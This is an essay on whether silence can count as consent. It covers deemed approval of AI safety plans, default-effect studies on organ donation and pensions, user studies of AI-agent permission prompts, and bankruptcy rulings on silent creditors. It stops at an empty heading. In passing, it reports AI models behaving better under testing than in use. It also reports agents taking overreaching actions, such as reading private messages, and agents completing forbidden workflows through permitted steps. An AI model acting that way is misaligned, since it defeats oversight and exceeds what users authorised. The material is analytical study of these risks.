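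An official who fears blame may also protect herself by refusing plans that she would have approved after a full review, because people tend to notice an accident more than a useful product that arrived late. If a one-line objection is enough to refuse a plan, such refusals could turn a deemed-approval rule into something close to deemed refusal. They would probably be rarer under a statute that requires findings.

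Her other option is to send the developer a list of questions, if doing so stops the clock. Some of the questions will be genuine, but such a rule also rewards questions asked only to gain time. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, made this argument about a proposal to let OIRA, the White House office that reviews agencies' draft rules, stop the clock while an agency answered its comments. The group thought this would encourage OIRA to send more demanding comments and take longer, and it welcomed the drafters' decision to drop the idea. It also welcomed the removal of language encouraging informal review before the clock started, because such review could have delayed agencies without using any of the official time.

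Limiting each filing to one pause would reduce the delay, but a regulator that had used its pause might then refuse the plan. Drafters cannot easily remove all of these options, and it isn't clear that they should, since regulators sometimes need more time.

### The value of waiting

Formal models of approval regulation help explain why a regulator might reasonably wait. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, treats drug review as an optimal stopping problem, in which the regulator repeatedly chooses between approving now and learning more. The regulator cares about its reputation for protecting consumers and finds an approval hard to reverse. Delay hurts it politically, because the company and organized patients want the product.

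In his model, the harm that the regulator has observed by time t is

X(t) = μt + σz(t).

Here μ is the product's true danger, σ measures how noisy the tests are, and z(t) is a random term with mean zero and variance t. If the regulator estimates μ by dividing the observed harm by the testing time, the typical error is σ/√t. The error after four months is half the error after one month, but halving it again takes another 12 months. Waiting therefore becomes less valuable as the regulator learns more.

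The regulator should approve only when the payoff exceeds both the expected damage to its reputation and the value of waiting for more information. This standard is stricter than requiring the benefits of approval to exceed its costs. In the earlier example, approving a plan with a 95% chance of being adequate was worth $4.5 million. Suppose another month of testing would catch every inadequate plan but reduce the benefit by $1 million. Waiting would be worth $8.55 million, so the regulator should wait. If testing caught only one inadequate plan in ten, waiting would be worth $4.05 million, so the regulator should approve now.

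A deadline that falls before the regulator would choose to decide makes the decision worse from the regulator's point of view. It might still help the public, because a regulator that worries mainly about its reputation may wait too long. The value of waiting also depends on someone using the time to study the plan. If nobody reads it, the regulator learns nothing about it by waiting another month. The case for deemed refusal then depends on the probability and size of the harm, or on the hope that someone will eventually read the plan.

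Carpenter's model gives one reason why a deadline might be fairer to newcomers. The regulator in his model is neutral, but it answers familiar companies faster, even those with below-average safety records, because it is less uncertain about them. Large companies can also survive a delay more easily. If new companies wait longest, they gain most from deemed approval and suffer most from deemed refusal. But the regulator also knows least about them, so a deemed approval may be riskier for them than for familiar companies. The model assumes that products arrive at a constant rate, so it cannot predict how many more filings a softer rule would attract.

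In *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, Carpenter and Ting (2007) model a company that chooses how much to test a product before submitting it to a regulator. The company knows more than the regulator, which sees the tests and can veto the product. When testing is short, wrongful approvals are more likely for large companies, which can test more cheaply, and wrongful refusals fall mostly on small ones. When testing is long, the pattern reverses. A well-funded developer's filing is therefore not necessarily the safest one to leave unread.

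These models rely on tests that give the regulator information. In *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*, Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009) assume that the experiments are observable and unbiased, and ask whether approval also affects consumers' confidence in new products. If consumers could not tell a deemed approval from a reviewed one, they would have less reason to trust either.

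Carpenter and Ezell consider whether the assumptions hold for frontier AI. Drug regulators can usually identify the product, know that a trial is taking place and estimate familiar risks, such as liver damage, from large samples. Some harms from AI are hard to imagine in advance, let alone assign a probability to. Developers may not share or even record all of their tests, and a model may behave better during testing than in use. In Carpenter's equation, longer testing averages out random noise, but it would not remove such a bias. The bias weakens the case for waiting for more of the same tests, but it is hardly a reason to approve by default, since it also makes the 95% figure harder to believe.

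They also note that developing a model can be risky even before its release, because someone might steal the weights. The calculation above counted refusal as zero, which is not quite right if a refused model remains on a poorly secured server.

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approval regulation of frontier AI may not exist yet, although better tests and experience with lighter rules could create them. They define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator uses data from required tests to decide whether a company may proceed. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out an approval scheme for frontier AI that requires the regulator's explicit approval. Deemed approval of an unread plan would meet neither standard, because the regulator would not have made a decision based on the evidence.

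A legislature might still accept deemed approval if it expected the regulator to catch mistakes after release. A study cited by Carpenter and Ezell suggests some caution about this, even for products that were reviewed before sale. It looked at drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 2008. Companies had committed to 85 further studies, and by 2013 they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments.

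## Experiments and field studies on people who do not respond

Whether deemed approval does more good than harm depends partly on how many of the unanswered plans are adequate. Deemed consent raises a similar question about how many of the people who say nothing want what the rule gives them. Researchers can't ask these people without ending their silence, but they can change the default and count how many people still do nothing.

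### Organ donors and new employees

In 2003 the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein published an online experiment with 161 people. One group imagined moving to a state where residents were not organ donors unless they signed up. They could keep or change that status. A second group imagined a state where residents were donors unless they opted out, and a third had to choose without a default. In the opt-in group 42% ended up as donors, compared with 82% of the opt-out group and 79% of the third group.

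Changing the default took one click, so effort explains little of the 40-point gap. Simmons held that silence can count as consent only if objecting is reasonably easy. The experiment met that condition, yet the default still made a large difference. However, the groups were small, and nobody was signing a real donor card.

The group without a default is the best guide to what people wanted. About 21% of that group refused to donate, whereas 58% of the opt-in group remained non-donors. If the groups were otherwise alike, nearly two thirds of those non-donors would have agreed to donate if they had been made to choose. Silence under opt-in was therefore poor evidence of refusal. It was better evidence of consent under opt-out, but mainly because most people were willing to donate. For a proposal that four in five people disliked, the same opt-out rule could have wrongly counted most of those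 who stayed silent as consenting.

Johnson and Goldstein suggested three reasons why defaults matter. People may take the default as a recommendation, they may want to avoid the effort or unpleasantness of deciding, or they may feel the losses from a change more strongly than the gains. They also suggested that many people may have no settled preference about organ donation until someone asks. If so, their silence would not be evidence of their wishes, because they would not have formed any.

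Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied employees of a large American health care and insurance company that offered a 401(k), a workplace pension plan funded partly from employees' salaries. Employees hired before 1 April 1998 had to enrol themselves. The company enrolled everyone hired after that date unless they declined, set their contribution at 3% of pay and put the money in a low-risk fund. After 3 to 15 months in the job, 37% of the earlier hires were in the plan, compared with 86% of the later ones.

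The company also ended a one-year waiting period on the same day, which could have affected participation too. To check, Madrian and Shea compared two groups of employees who had to enrol themselves, only one of which had to wait the full year. After 15 to 27 months, participation was 48.7% in the group that waited and 49.4% in the other, so the waiting period seems to have made almost no difference.

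A rough calculation shows that the later hires' silence was weak evidence that they wanted the plan. It assumes that the earlier and later hires wanted the same things on average, and that anyone who would enrol unprompted would also stay in if the company enrolled them. On those assumptions, 37% of employees wanted the plan enough to join by themselves, 14% disliked it enough to leave, and the other 49% kept whichever default they were given. Of every 86 employees who did not opt out, only 37 would have joined by themselves in that time.

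Participation among the earlier hires rose from 37% to 49% over the following year, although by then those who stayed could also get a contribution from their employer. Some of the people who had not enrolled were presumably putting it off rather than refusing, so it would have been wrong to treat their first year of silence as a final no.

The default also affected how much people saved. Among the automatically enrolled participants, 76% contributed 3%, a rate that only 11% of participants had chosen when they enrolled themselves. Some of the automatically enrolled participants would otherwise have saved nothing. But Madrian and Shea estimate that about 12% of the later hires were contributing 3% when they would have joined at a different rate without automatic enrolment, and the rule may have led some of them to save less.

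Madrian and Shea think that many employees took the default as investment advice from the company. In a sense, such employees accept the 3% rate, but they do so because they trust whoever set it. If the company had chosen the rate to suit itself, about as many employees might have stayed silent. This matters for any deemed-consent rule that lets the party that benefits from silence write the form.

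Silence under opt-in also misrepresented some employees more than others. Among the earlier hires, who had to opt in, participation ranged from 13% to 68% across pay groups. Under automatic enrolment, it ranged from 80% to 95%. Most low-paid staff kept a pension when they were enrolled automatically, though an employer looking only at the opt-in figures might have concluded that they did not want one.

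### How large default effects are

Famous experiments tend to have striking results, so they may exaggerate the usual effect of a default. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants. On average, making an option the default increased its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). A Columbia Business School summary gives the average effect as 27% for a choice between two options. If half of people would choose the option without the default, the standard conversion of 0.68 standard deviations gives about the same result, with uptake rising to roughly 77%.

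The average hides large differences between studies. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) points out that the meta-analysis has an I² of 98%, which suggests that almost all of the variation in results comes from real differences between studies rather than chance. Many of the studies found no effect, or found that people chose the option less often when it was the default. A lawyer therefore cannot subtract the average effect from the number of silent creditors to find how many really agreed.

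Researchers also dispute whether the published studies are a fair sample. Defaults are one kind of "nudge", a change in how a choice is presented that leaves all the options open. A large 2022 meta-analysis of nudges by Mertens and colleagues found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations and moderate publication bias. Publication bias arises when researchers or journals leave disappointing results unpublished, which makes the average published result too high.

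Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, replied that the bias was the main finding. After correcting the data from Mertens and colleagues for it, they found no remaining evidence that nudges work. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also interpreted the data quite differently from Mertens and colleagues, and stressed the need to understand when nudges help.

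Corrections for publication bias can mislead if they rest on false assumptions about how much bias there is, as *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* notes. A better check is to look at trials whose results are available whether or not they were interesting. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* describes one such comparison, in which DellaVigna and Linos obtained the complete records of 126 randomized trials, covering 23 million people, run by two American nudge units (teams that test nudges for public bodies). These nudges raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points for those in academic journals. The smaller effect was still statistically reliable.

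All of these figures mix defaults with other nudges, such as reminders and reworded letters, so they do not show that defaults have little effect. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) reviews later studies, which have repeatedly found that automatic enrolment greatly increases participation in pension schemes. It seems safe to say that defaults can have a large effect on who joins a scheme, but not that they will in every case.

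*Emotion Beyond Bias* reports that how strongly people respond to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option it favours, but not on whether someone tells them about the nudge. The role of prior preference is mildly reassuring for defenders of deemed consent, since it suggests that people resist defaults they dislike. But the finding about disclosure suggests that a warning on the form that silence will count as a yes may not change many people's behaviour.

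### From registered consent to outcomes

Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. They counted as donors the people who had signed up in opt-in countries and the people who had not opted out in opt-out countries. In the opt-in countries, the share of donors ranged from 4.25% in Denmark to 27.5% in the Netherlands. Sweden had the lowest share of the opt-out countries, at 85.9%, and most of the others were above 99%. The Dutch figure came after a campaign that sent more than 12 million letters asking people to register, in a country of 15.8 million.

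It is hard to believe that over 99% of Austrians or Hungarians wanted to be donors, since a fifth of the people in the online experiment refused when they had to choose. The comparison is rough because the experiment asked different people a hypothetical question. But in practice opting out meant forms, calls or letters rather than a click, and many people who would have said no probably never did so.

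Donation rates were higher in countries with opt-out laws, but not several times higher, as they should have been if those countries had treated every silent person as a willing donor and acted on it. Johnson and Goldstein studied donations from people who had died between 1991 and 2001. After they adjusted for differences in religion, education and transplant facilities, opt-out laws were associated with an increase from 14.1 to 16.4 donors per million people, or about 16%. An earlier study of a wider set of countries in 1999 had found a larger increase, from 10.8 to 16.9 per million.

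| Measure | Opt-in countries | Opt-out countries |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of people counted as consenting | 15% | 98% |
| Actual donors per million people, 1991–2001 | 14.1 | 16.4 |
| Actual donors per million people, wider set of countries, 1999 | 10.8 | 16.9 |

The averages in the first row weight each country equally. The three rows also cover different countries, but that can hardly explain why consent was more than six times as common while donations rose by 16% to 56%.

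Being registered as a donor does not always lead to a transplant, because sometimes families object or doctors hesitate to rely on someone's silence, and some organs have no suitable recipient. *Does changing defaults save lives? (2019)*, a review of opt-out policies, concludes that presumed consent is one of many factors that affect the number of organs donated. It recommends that governments also invest in the health services that obtain and transplant organs.

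These comparisons also cannot show what would happen if a particular country changed its law. Countries that adopted opt-out rules may have differed from other countries in ways the researchers did not measure. Before-and-after figures from one country can also mislead, because a government that changes the default may also advertise the change and hire more transplant staff.

When doctors ask the relatives before relying on a register, they check the presumption of consent against what the dead person probably wanted. This makes a mistaken presumption less harmful, but it also weakens the law's intended effect. A third-party release in a bankruptcy plan, by contrast, may take effect without a similar check for each creditor.

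Pensions show a similar gap between enrolment and outcome. Choi and colleagues studied nine American firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic increases in contributions, or both. They compared 62,430 people hired in the year after each change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Earlier methods would have predicted an increase in saving of 2.6% of income, but the long-run increase was 0.6% once they allowed for what happened later.

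Part of the reason is that people who were not automatically enrolled gradually caught up. Employees also often changed jobs before they were fully entitled to their employer's contributions, and they withdrew 42% of the money in their accounts when they left. Many people who had saved by not responding therefore took the money out once they had an occasion to think about it.

Many employees also objected when the default became more demanding. In 21 plans that raised contributions automatically unless the employee opted out, only 43% of employees took the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. A well-known earlier study had put acceptance at about 85%, but it mostly counted opt-outs made before the first increase was due. In the larger set of plans run by the investment company Vanguard, acceptance was about 60%.

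This fits the view that people stay silent when a default does them little harm and speak up when they notice a loss. Britain is an exception, having raised its minimum default contribution from 2% to 5% and then 8% of income without a significant increase in opt-outs. However, opting out also became more expensive there, because employees who did so lost a larger employer contribution.

The supplier with a $300 claim against a bankrupt company is in a worse position than the employee, who can see their pay shrink. If the supplier gives up a lawsuit against former directors by staying silent, no money leaves their bank account, and they may not notice the loss for years. Silence on such a ballot is therefore probably weaker evidence of agreement than silence about a pension contribution, although none of these studies tested this.

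Opt-out rates in US class actions raise the same difficulty. A settlement usually binds every class member who does not opt out. The court must order the best practicable notice, but a member can be bound even if the notice never reaches them. A member may stay silent because the settlement is good, because suing alone over $30 would make no sense, or because the notice went to an old address. A very low opt-out rate is consistent with all three explanations.

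We would learn more from the number of members who claim their share of the money, since filing a claim at least shows that the notice arrived. But a claim is not clear evidence that the member likes the settlement. Someone who dislikes it but misses the opt-out date still has a reason to take the money, because the settlement will bind them anyway.

### Whether an express yes is better evidence

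Even when people are asked and must answer, their answers may reveal little. Many AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as sending emails or buying tickets for a user, stop and ask the user before taking certain actions. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found this kind of approval in 15 of the 21 commercial and open-source agent systems they examined. They complain that a single programming task can produce dozens of requests, so users end up clicking "OK" out of habit.

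*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, August 2026) tested three ways of giving permission. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions. The other 7, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for.

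The first group had to allow or deny every action. In the second group, an AI model allowed some actions and sent the rest to the user. Participants in the third group first set four standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

The third group, who had written their own rules, blocked about 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with about 60% in the first group and 54% in the second. After adjustment, the third group's rate was 20 percentage points below the first group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 8 to 32 points. The difference between the third and second groups was less certain.

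Participants in the third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the rules mostly postponed the decision. Over 35 simulated days, the agent attempted 245 overreaching actions. The rules automatically blocked 31, allowed 15 and sent 199 back to the participants, who approved 133 and denied 66. The agent therefore carried out 148 overreaching actions, 133 of them with users' express approval.

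Participants who chose "ask" may have felt they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan's data cannot show whether this is why they approved so often. People who chose "never" for private information did not see those requests later, so the people in the third group who did see them were a self-selected subset. Yan also added participants to the third group after random assignment had ended, though the result was similar without them.

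It would also be a mistake to count all 133 approvals as errors, because Yan defined overreach by the assigned task, not by what the user would have liked. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and 30 of the 34 people in the first group allowed it too. Many of them may have thought the call was a good idea. Approvals of reading private messages are harder to explain this way. In the third group, 17 of the 23 people who saw that request approved it, compared with 12 of 34 in the first group.

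Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control. They may have been more relaxed than usual because the simulation involved no real inbox or bank account, but the result is still a reason not to judge whether a consent form protects people by how satisfied they are with it.

People who use agents at work do not always read permission requests carefully either. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

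These answers are self-reported, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that more than a third of the practitioners have actually become less careful. But about 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. They seem to have focused mostly on requests where they thought a mistake would be serious, which is sensible if they can recognize those requests.

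People sometimes can't recognize a dangerous request, because the danger is not visible in it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoices into a file and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the file name look fine, so a person who sees only the final request has no reason to refuse.

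They gave 80 volunteers 12 such requests each, half of them unsafe, and varied what the approval screen showed. The simplest version had a short description of the action. The next added the action's exact details, and the third added the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The last had the same facts as the log but arranged them to show what the action would lead to.

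| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, arranged by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Reviewers were 1.7 times as likely to approve a safe request as an unsafe one when they saw the short description, and about 3.6 times as likely when they saw the last screen. An express yes was therefore much better evidence of safety when reviewers could see what mattered, but reviewing took them about twice as long. The study was small and exploratory, and the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance.

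In the earlier example of a regulator that skims every filing and spends its time on the suspicious ones, adequate plans were three times as likely to go unanswered as inadequate ones. Given these ratios, silence from that regulator would be stronger evidence than a yes from someone who had seen only the short description. The regulator's numbers were invented for illustration, so the comparison shows only that an express answer is not necessarily more informative than silence.

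None of the experiments on AI agents tested silence. Each request waited until the user allowed or denied it, so the results cover only express approval, not what would have happened if unanswered requests had gone ahead after a minute. They do weaken one argument against deemed consent, because that argument assumes that a person who says yes has considered the question. But the difference between approving a request without reading it and not responding still matters to a court, because the person who clicked had the request in front of them, while a creditor who returns no ballot may never have received it.

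### From individuals to agencies

The pension figures are weak evidence that about half of a regulator's silences mean nothing, because individuals and agencies are silent for different reasons. A new employee may ignore a pension form because retirement is far away and nobody will ask about it. An official who reviews AI safety plans is paid to read them, has a supervisor and may have to explain a missed deadline to a legislature. If she does not answer, the more likely causes are a backlog, an unresolved disagreement among the staff or a decision that no objection was needed.

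The studies of approval screens are a little closer to the regulator's situation, since their reviewers also judge requests from a party that knows more than they do. An official who has approved 40 similar plans might well start to skim the next one. But the volunteers' error rates can't be used to predict the agency's, because the volunteers decided in under a minute and mostly alone, while several specialists could spend weeks on a safety plan.

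The finding that reviewers made fewer errors when they could see the relevant history might carry over to AI safety plans. A regulator could require each updated plan to begin by stating what has changed since the last version and what the change allows the developer to do. This would help under either default and would be cheap to test.

Researchers would have to look at an agency's own records to learn what its silence means. The records might show whether anyone opened an unanswered file, how far the review had got when the deadline passed, and whether the products that went ahead without an answer later caused more harm than those an official approved.

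## Bankruptcy courts on creditors who do not vote or opt out

Bankruptcy judges often have to decide what silence means, because many creditors ignore the ballots that bankrupt companies send them. A US company that cannot pay its debts can use Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code to keep operating while it works out a plan for how much each group of creditors will receive and when. The company sends its creditors a ballot and a document explaining the plan. After they vote, a judge decides whether to confirm the plan. A confirmed plan works like a contract between the company and all its creditors, including those who voted no or never replied.

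### How creditors vote

A plan sorts creditors into classes with similar claims. Suppliers with unpaid invoices might form one class, while a bank with a mortgage on the factory usually has a class to itself. Creditors can vote only if their class is "impaired", which roughly means the plan changes their legal rights. Under section 1126 of the Code, an impaired class accepts the plan if more than half of the creditors who vote say yes, and those saying yes hold at least two thirds of the voters' claims by value.

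Suppose a company owes $10 million to a class of 100 creditors. Only 12 of them vote, and 8 vote yes. The 12 voters hold claims of $1.5 million, of which the 8 hold $1.1 million. The class accepts because the yes votes come from 67% of the voters, who hold 73% of the voters' claims. Yet those 8 creditors are only 8% of the class and hold 11% of its claims.

The 88 silent creditors have an average claim of about $97,000. If two of them with claims of that size had voted no, the yes votes would have fallen to 65% by value and the class would have rejected the plan. Section 1126 leaves the decision to the creditors who vote, without assuming that the others agree.

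Leaving silent creditors out of the count can also cause a plan to fail. Radwan (2025), in *Get Out the Vote*, gives an example in which three creditors with claims totalling $110,000 vote yes, one with a claim of $100,000 votes no, and two with claims totalling $120,000 do not vote. The class rejects the plan because the creditors who voted yes hold only 52% of the voters' claims. If the two silent creditors had voted yes, the share would have been 70% and the class would have accepted. Until Congress adopted the current Code in 1978, the law measured support against all the creditors in a class, so not voting had the same effect as voting no.

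Some classes of creditors are not asked to vote on the plan. The law conclusively presumes that an unimpaired class accepts it, and deems a class that will receive nothing to have rejected it. These presumptions are guesses about how the creditors would vote, based on how the plan treats them, and do not depend on anyone failing to respond.

If every impaired class accepts, the judge can confirm the plan without asking whether it is fair to each class. If some do not, the company can still seek confirmation through cramdown. At least one impaired class must have accepted, and the company must show that the plan is "fair and equitable" to the classes that did not accept and does not discriminate unfairly against them. "Fair and equitable" generally means that a secured creditor keeps a lien on the collateral until the company has paid the full value of the claim. For unsecured creditors, it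 means that nobody who ranks below them receives anything unless the unsecured creditors are paid in full.

### When nobody in a class votes

Congress wrote no rule for a class in which every creditor stays silent. The leading case is the Tenth Circuit's *In re Ruti-Sweetwater, Inc.* (1988). Allan, Janet and Hildegard Heins had won a judgment of $30,000, plus $8,000 in interest, against a group of timeshare companies in Utah, and had a lien on some of the companies' land. The companies' 120-page plan had 83 classes of secured creditors, and the Heinses made up one of them. The plan replaced their lien on the land with one on unsold timeshare weeks, but provided for full payment, with interest, within four years.

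The Heinses neither voted nor objected, and 19 other secured classes also returned no votes. At the confirmation hearing, the companies' lawyer asked the judge to treat all 20 classes as having accepted. Nobody present objected, so the judge agreed, and confirmed the plan on 8 June 1984. The Heinses' lawyer first appeared four days later, when the court was dividing the money from the sale of the land.

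The Tenth Circuit held that the Heinses' inaction counted as acceptance. It reasoned that a creditor should not be able to "sit idly by" while others negotiate a plan and then attack it after confirmation, because no company could then rely on its plan. It also agreed with the district court that a company would otherwise have to imagine and refute the objections of absent creditors. The court considered itself free to presume acceptance because Congress had dropped the old rule that a missing vote counted against the plan. Since the Heinses were treated as having accepted, the bankruptcy judge did not have to ask whether the plan was fair to them.

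The reliance argument is a good reason to reject a late objection, but a weaker reason to treat silence as acceptance. The court could have held that the Heinses lost their right to complain by missing the deadline, while still requiring judges in later cases to check whether a plan is fair to silent classes before confirming it.

Many courts have refused to follow the Tenth Circuit's decision, mostly because of the wording of the Code. Under Section 1126, the test is whether creditors have accepted the plan. In *In re Vita Corp.* (2008), an Illinois district court noted that Congress could instead have made the test whether creditors had "not rejected" it. The bankruptcy rules also require an acceptance to be in writing and signed. In *In re Thomas Orthodontics*, the court reasoned that Congress knew how to write a presumption of acceptance because it had written one for unimpaired classes.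 An Alabama bankruptcy court called the Tenth Circuit's ruling "a case of the tail wagging the dog" because it thought the Tenth Circuit had started from its wish to save a complicated plan.

In *M. Long Arabians* (1989), a Ninth Circuit bankruptcy appellate panel held that a creditor must affirmatively accept a plan. The creditor in that case could not vote without the court's permission, because the company had disputed its claim, and it had not asked for permission. But it had objected to the plan, as the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Consensual Plans with Non-voting Classes When the Failure to Vote Means Acceptance* notes, so it would have been strange to treat its failure to vote as acceptance.

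Two bankruptcy judges in Texas have taken a third approach and ignored classes in which nobody voted. In *Franco's Paving*, three classes voted unanimously for the plan and three cast no votes. The judge reasoned that section 1126 requires calculating a fraction, the yes votes divided by all the votes. With no votes, the fraction is 0/0, which has no value, so the judge concluded that Congress cannot have meant the section to apply. The judge in *Hot'z Power Wash* agreed and added that the Internal Revenue Service usually does not vote and often has a class to itself, so if its silence counted as a rejection, nearly every company that owed taxes would have to go through cramdown.

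Radwan shows that the arithmetic is easy to repair. Instead of dividing, one can ask whether the number of yes votes is greater than half the number of votes cast:

yes votes > ½ × votes cast

If no one in a class votes, the class has not accepted, because 0 is not more than half of 0. The test by value would be satisfied, since it requires only "at least" two thirds, and 0 is at least two thirds of 0. Radwan still prefers to ignore silent classes for policy reasons, but she accepts that the requirement that "each" impaired class accept is hard to get around.

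| How the court treats a class with no votes | Does the silence force the company into cramdown? | Can the silent class be the one class that must accept? |
|---|---|---|
| As accepting | No | Usually not |
| As rejecting | Yes | No |
| As if it did not exist | No | No |

As the last column shows, courts mostly agree that a class that doesn't vote cannot serve as the one accepting class that cramdown requires. Weil, a law firm, describes a case in which a company tried to use the rule from *Ruti-Sweetwater* to meet this requirement. The judge accepted the rule but refused to extend it that far. The requirement exists to ensure that somebody with a stake in the outcome has approved the plan, and a class that ignored its ballots cannot show that. Small businesses are an exception because, since 2019, a special set of rules has let them use cramdown without any accepting class.

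Writers disagree about which view prevails. According to Radwan, the majority rule treats silence as rejection. Barefoot, Schwartz and Massey report in *Solving the Ruti-Sweetwater Problem* that lower courts in most federal circuits have followed *Ruti-Sweetwater*, though many courts in the same circuits have not. Both accounts could be correct, since Radwan seems to count decisions, while Barefoot, Schwartz and Massey count circuits. No other federal appeals court has settled the question, which comes up often enough to matter. In *In re Homan, Inc.* (2005), a case in the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Northern District of Ohio, creditors in only two classes had voted to accept the plan, and seven classes had cast no votes.

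Barefoot and his colleagues want Congress to make silence count as acceptance. They think courts already tend to follow *Ruti-Sweetwater* in large cases, where a fight over one silent class could upset a settlement among many creditors. In the bankruptcy of Adelphia, a cable company, it also helped that the plan had warned creditors that not voting would count as acceptance. The judge in *Hot'z Power Wash* gave a similar warning little weight because the rules require an acceptance to be in writing. Barefoot and his colleagues add that the problem is growing because more foreign companies now use Chapter 11, and their creditors may not read English or know how American bankruptcy works. This strengthens the case for a clear rule, but it also gives reason to doubt that these creditors' silence means they accept the plan.

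If a court wrongly treats a silent class as rejecting, the company must spend time and money showing that its plan is fair. If the court wrongly treats the class as accepting, an unfair plan might go through without anyone checking it on the class's behalf. A fair plan should usually survive the check, so for an ordinary business, the case for treating silence as rejection seems stronger when the check takes less time and money. The Heinses' case was an unusually easy one for treating silence as acceptance, because the plan paid them in full anyway.

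### Third-party releases after Purdue

The creditors' vote settles how much the company itself will pay. A third-party release instead ends creditors' claims against others, such as the company's directors, owners or lenders, who often want the release in exchange for putting money into the plan or supporting it. A creditor who is content with the payment may still want to sue a director, so a vote for the plan does not necessarily show agreement to the release.

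For years, many bankruptcy courts approved plans that imposed such releases on creditors who had not agreed to them. In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma L.P.* (2024), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Bankruptcy Code does not authorize a release of this kind without the consent of the people whose claims it ends. Purdue made the opioid painkiller OxyContin, and its plan would have protected members of the Sackler family, who owned the company, from opioid lawsuits.

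The defenders of the plan relied on section 1123(b)(6), which allows a plan to include "any other appropriate provision" consistent with the Code. Jones Day's *Southern District of Texas Clarifies Post-Purdue Course for Consensual Third-Party Releases* sets out the majority's reasons for reading these words narrowly. The words end a list of powers that all concern the bankrupt company and its dealings with creditors, so they cover only similar powers. A bankrupt company must also make almost all its assets available to creditors to have its debts cancelled, and the Court would not let others get the same benefit by calling it a release. Congress had expressly allowed similar releases only for asbestos claims. The four dissenters thought that "appropriate" was broad enough to cover the plan's releases and pointed to decades of bankruptcy practice.

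The majority said it was not questioning consensual releases, but it did not say what makes a release consensual. It also did not decide how to treat a plan that pays the released claims in full or, as the Congressional Research Service notes, whether courts should undo plans that companies had already carried out.

Companies therefore had a strong incentive to show that their creditors had consented. Many sent ballots or forms stating that anyone who did not tick an opt-out box would give the release. Bloomberg Law's *Gol Bankruptcy Ruling Narrows Gap Over Liability Shield Consent* (2025) reported that most courts had accepted such forms, though a growing minority had not. The judges have relied on three bodies of law: state contract law, federal bankruptcy law, and the rules on defendants who ignore a lawsuit.

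### Consent as a matter of contract

The US Trustee, a Justice Department official who monitors bankruptcy cases, argues that a release is an agreement between two parties who are not bankrupt, such as a creditor and a director. If the director had made the same offer outside bankruptcy, state contract law would decide whether the creditor had accepted. On this view, nothing in the Bankruptcy Code replaces that law, so silence ordinarily does not count as acceptance of an offer, and should not here.

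The Trustee made this objection when Gol, a Brazilian airline, proposed an opt-out release that covered, among others, the lenders who had financed the airline during its bankruptcy and a group of its noteholders. Judge Martin Glenn overruled the objection in May 2025. According to Cooley's *Opting Out of the Opt-Out* (2025), he thought federal contract law applied, and he relied on a close reading of *Purdue* and on cases from the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

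On 1 December 2025, Judge Denise Cote of the federal district court in Manhattan reversed the decision and struck out the releases. Dechert's *Second Circuit To Address Opt-Out Third-Party Releases Post-Purdue* (2026) quotes the central sentence of her opinion: "outside of rare exceptions, consent cannot be implied from silence". Gol had also argued that its creditors had consented to the bankruptcy court's authority over them. Cote replied that even if they had, this did not mean they had agreed to any release the court might approve.

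Five weeks later, a bankruptcy judge in the same federal district upheld an opt-out release for a different Brazilian airline, Azul. The facts differed in an important way because Azul had changed its plan so that the release covered only creditors who returned a ballot and left the opt-out box blank (Chafetz and Seltzer, *Opt-Out Or Opt-In*). Judge Sean Lane held that he could infer consent from the act of returning a ballot and voting for the plan, under both New York contract law and federal law.

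This answers the worry about unopened envelopes, since a creditor who returns a ballot has at least handled it, but it doesn't show that the creditor noticed the opt-out box. It also leaves the company with fewer releases, because small creditors seldom vote. According to Chafetz and Seltzer, so few of Azul's small unsecured creditors returned their ballots that Azul chose not to bind that class at all. They worry that people will pay less for a release that reaches fewer creditors. This is true, but it mainly shows how much of the value of an opt-out release comes from creditors who never responded.

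### Consent as a matter of federal law

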